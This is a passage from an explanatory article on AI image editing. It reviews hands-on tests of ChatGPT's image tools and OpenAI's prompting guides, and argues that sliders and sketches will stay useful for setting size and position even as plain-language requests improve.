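Other hands-on tests were also encouraging. In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), someone planning a tattoo circled the part of the design she wanted to change. ChatGPT revised the design, then produced a version between the two when she asked for one. gen-ai.news' *ChatGPT Sketch turns your bad drawings into detailed AI images* (2026) reports that The Verge drew a rough cat with a mouse and got a realistic photograph. The model followed the sketch's general shape but not its wobbly lines. That could be a mistake if the user drew something crooked on purpose, such as a clock.

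PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI's New Image Model on Real Photos* tested Sunburst on four photographs, with one prompt each. The model turned a summer landscape into winter, relit a portrait, changed a midday street into a rainy night and put flowers on a black background. The reviewer found that faces, buildings and layouts survived very well, but warned that fine textures and small text will differ from the original. All four edits changed large parts of the picture, so they don't test whether the model can make a small change, such as shrinking one clock, and leave the rest of the picture alone.

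Not every reviewer was pleased with the quality. TechRadar's *'The noise patterns are awful'* tested the model after complaints on Reddit and agreed with them, describing a synthetic fuzz over even the sharpest pictures. These reviews rely on a few examples judged by eye, so they can't establish a failure rate, but they show the new model still has visible flaws.

OpenAI is more cautious in its advice to developers than in its announcement. Its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends checking results for unwanted changes, repeating requests to see how consistent the results are, and testing a whole series of edits. Masks only guide these models, as explained earlier, and OpenAI doesn't let developers combine a mask with a drawn overlay in the same request.

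OpenAI has since published the *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* for a successor model, which also comes in Flare and Sunburst versions. The guide still tells users to say what should change and what must stay the same, and to refine one thing at a time.

### Will plain language be enough?

Better models may well make most of these controls unnecessary. Typing or speaking a request needs no training, and it suits people who know what they want, such as a warmer picture, but not which settings would achieve it. The newest commercial editors also misread far fewer clear requests than older ones did. A language model can also operate the precise tools itself, as the one in I2E does with layers.

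But even a model that understands every request perfectly has to guess a size the user didn't give. Suppose the user wants the clock somewhere between 30 and 90 percent of its current width, with every width equally likely, and will accept anything within 5 percentage points of the ideal. The model's best first guess is the middle, 60 percent, which is acceptable only 17 percent of the time. If the user replies "bigger" or "smaller" after each miss and the model tries the middle of the remaining range, half of users are satisfied by the second picture and 92 percent by the third. The model needs 2.4 pictures on average.

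With a working slider or a handle on the clock's edge, the user could set the width in one movement. They could also type "two thirds as wide", but often they won't know the right width until they see it. A curve, the position of a lamp and the pattern of a tile are also easier to show than to describe. OpenAI gives a similar reason for Sketch, and its product lead for images, Adele Li, also told Axios that the tool should make people more engaged in creating a picture.

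Better language models will probably reduce the need for controls that identify an object, since a phrase like "the clock above the stove" is usually clear enough. They are less likely to replace controls for size, shape and position. Researchers could check this by adapting the reproduction test to edits. They would give people a source image and an edited target, have some type and others use sliders, sketches or comments with the same current model, and compare how close each group came to the target and how long it took.
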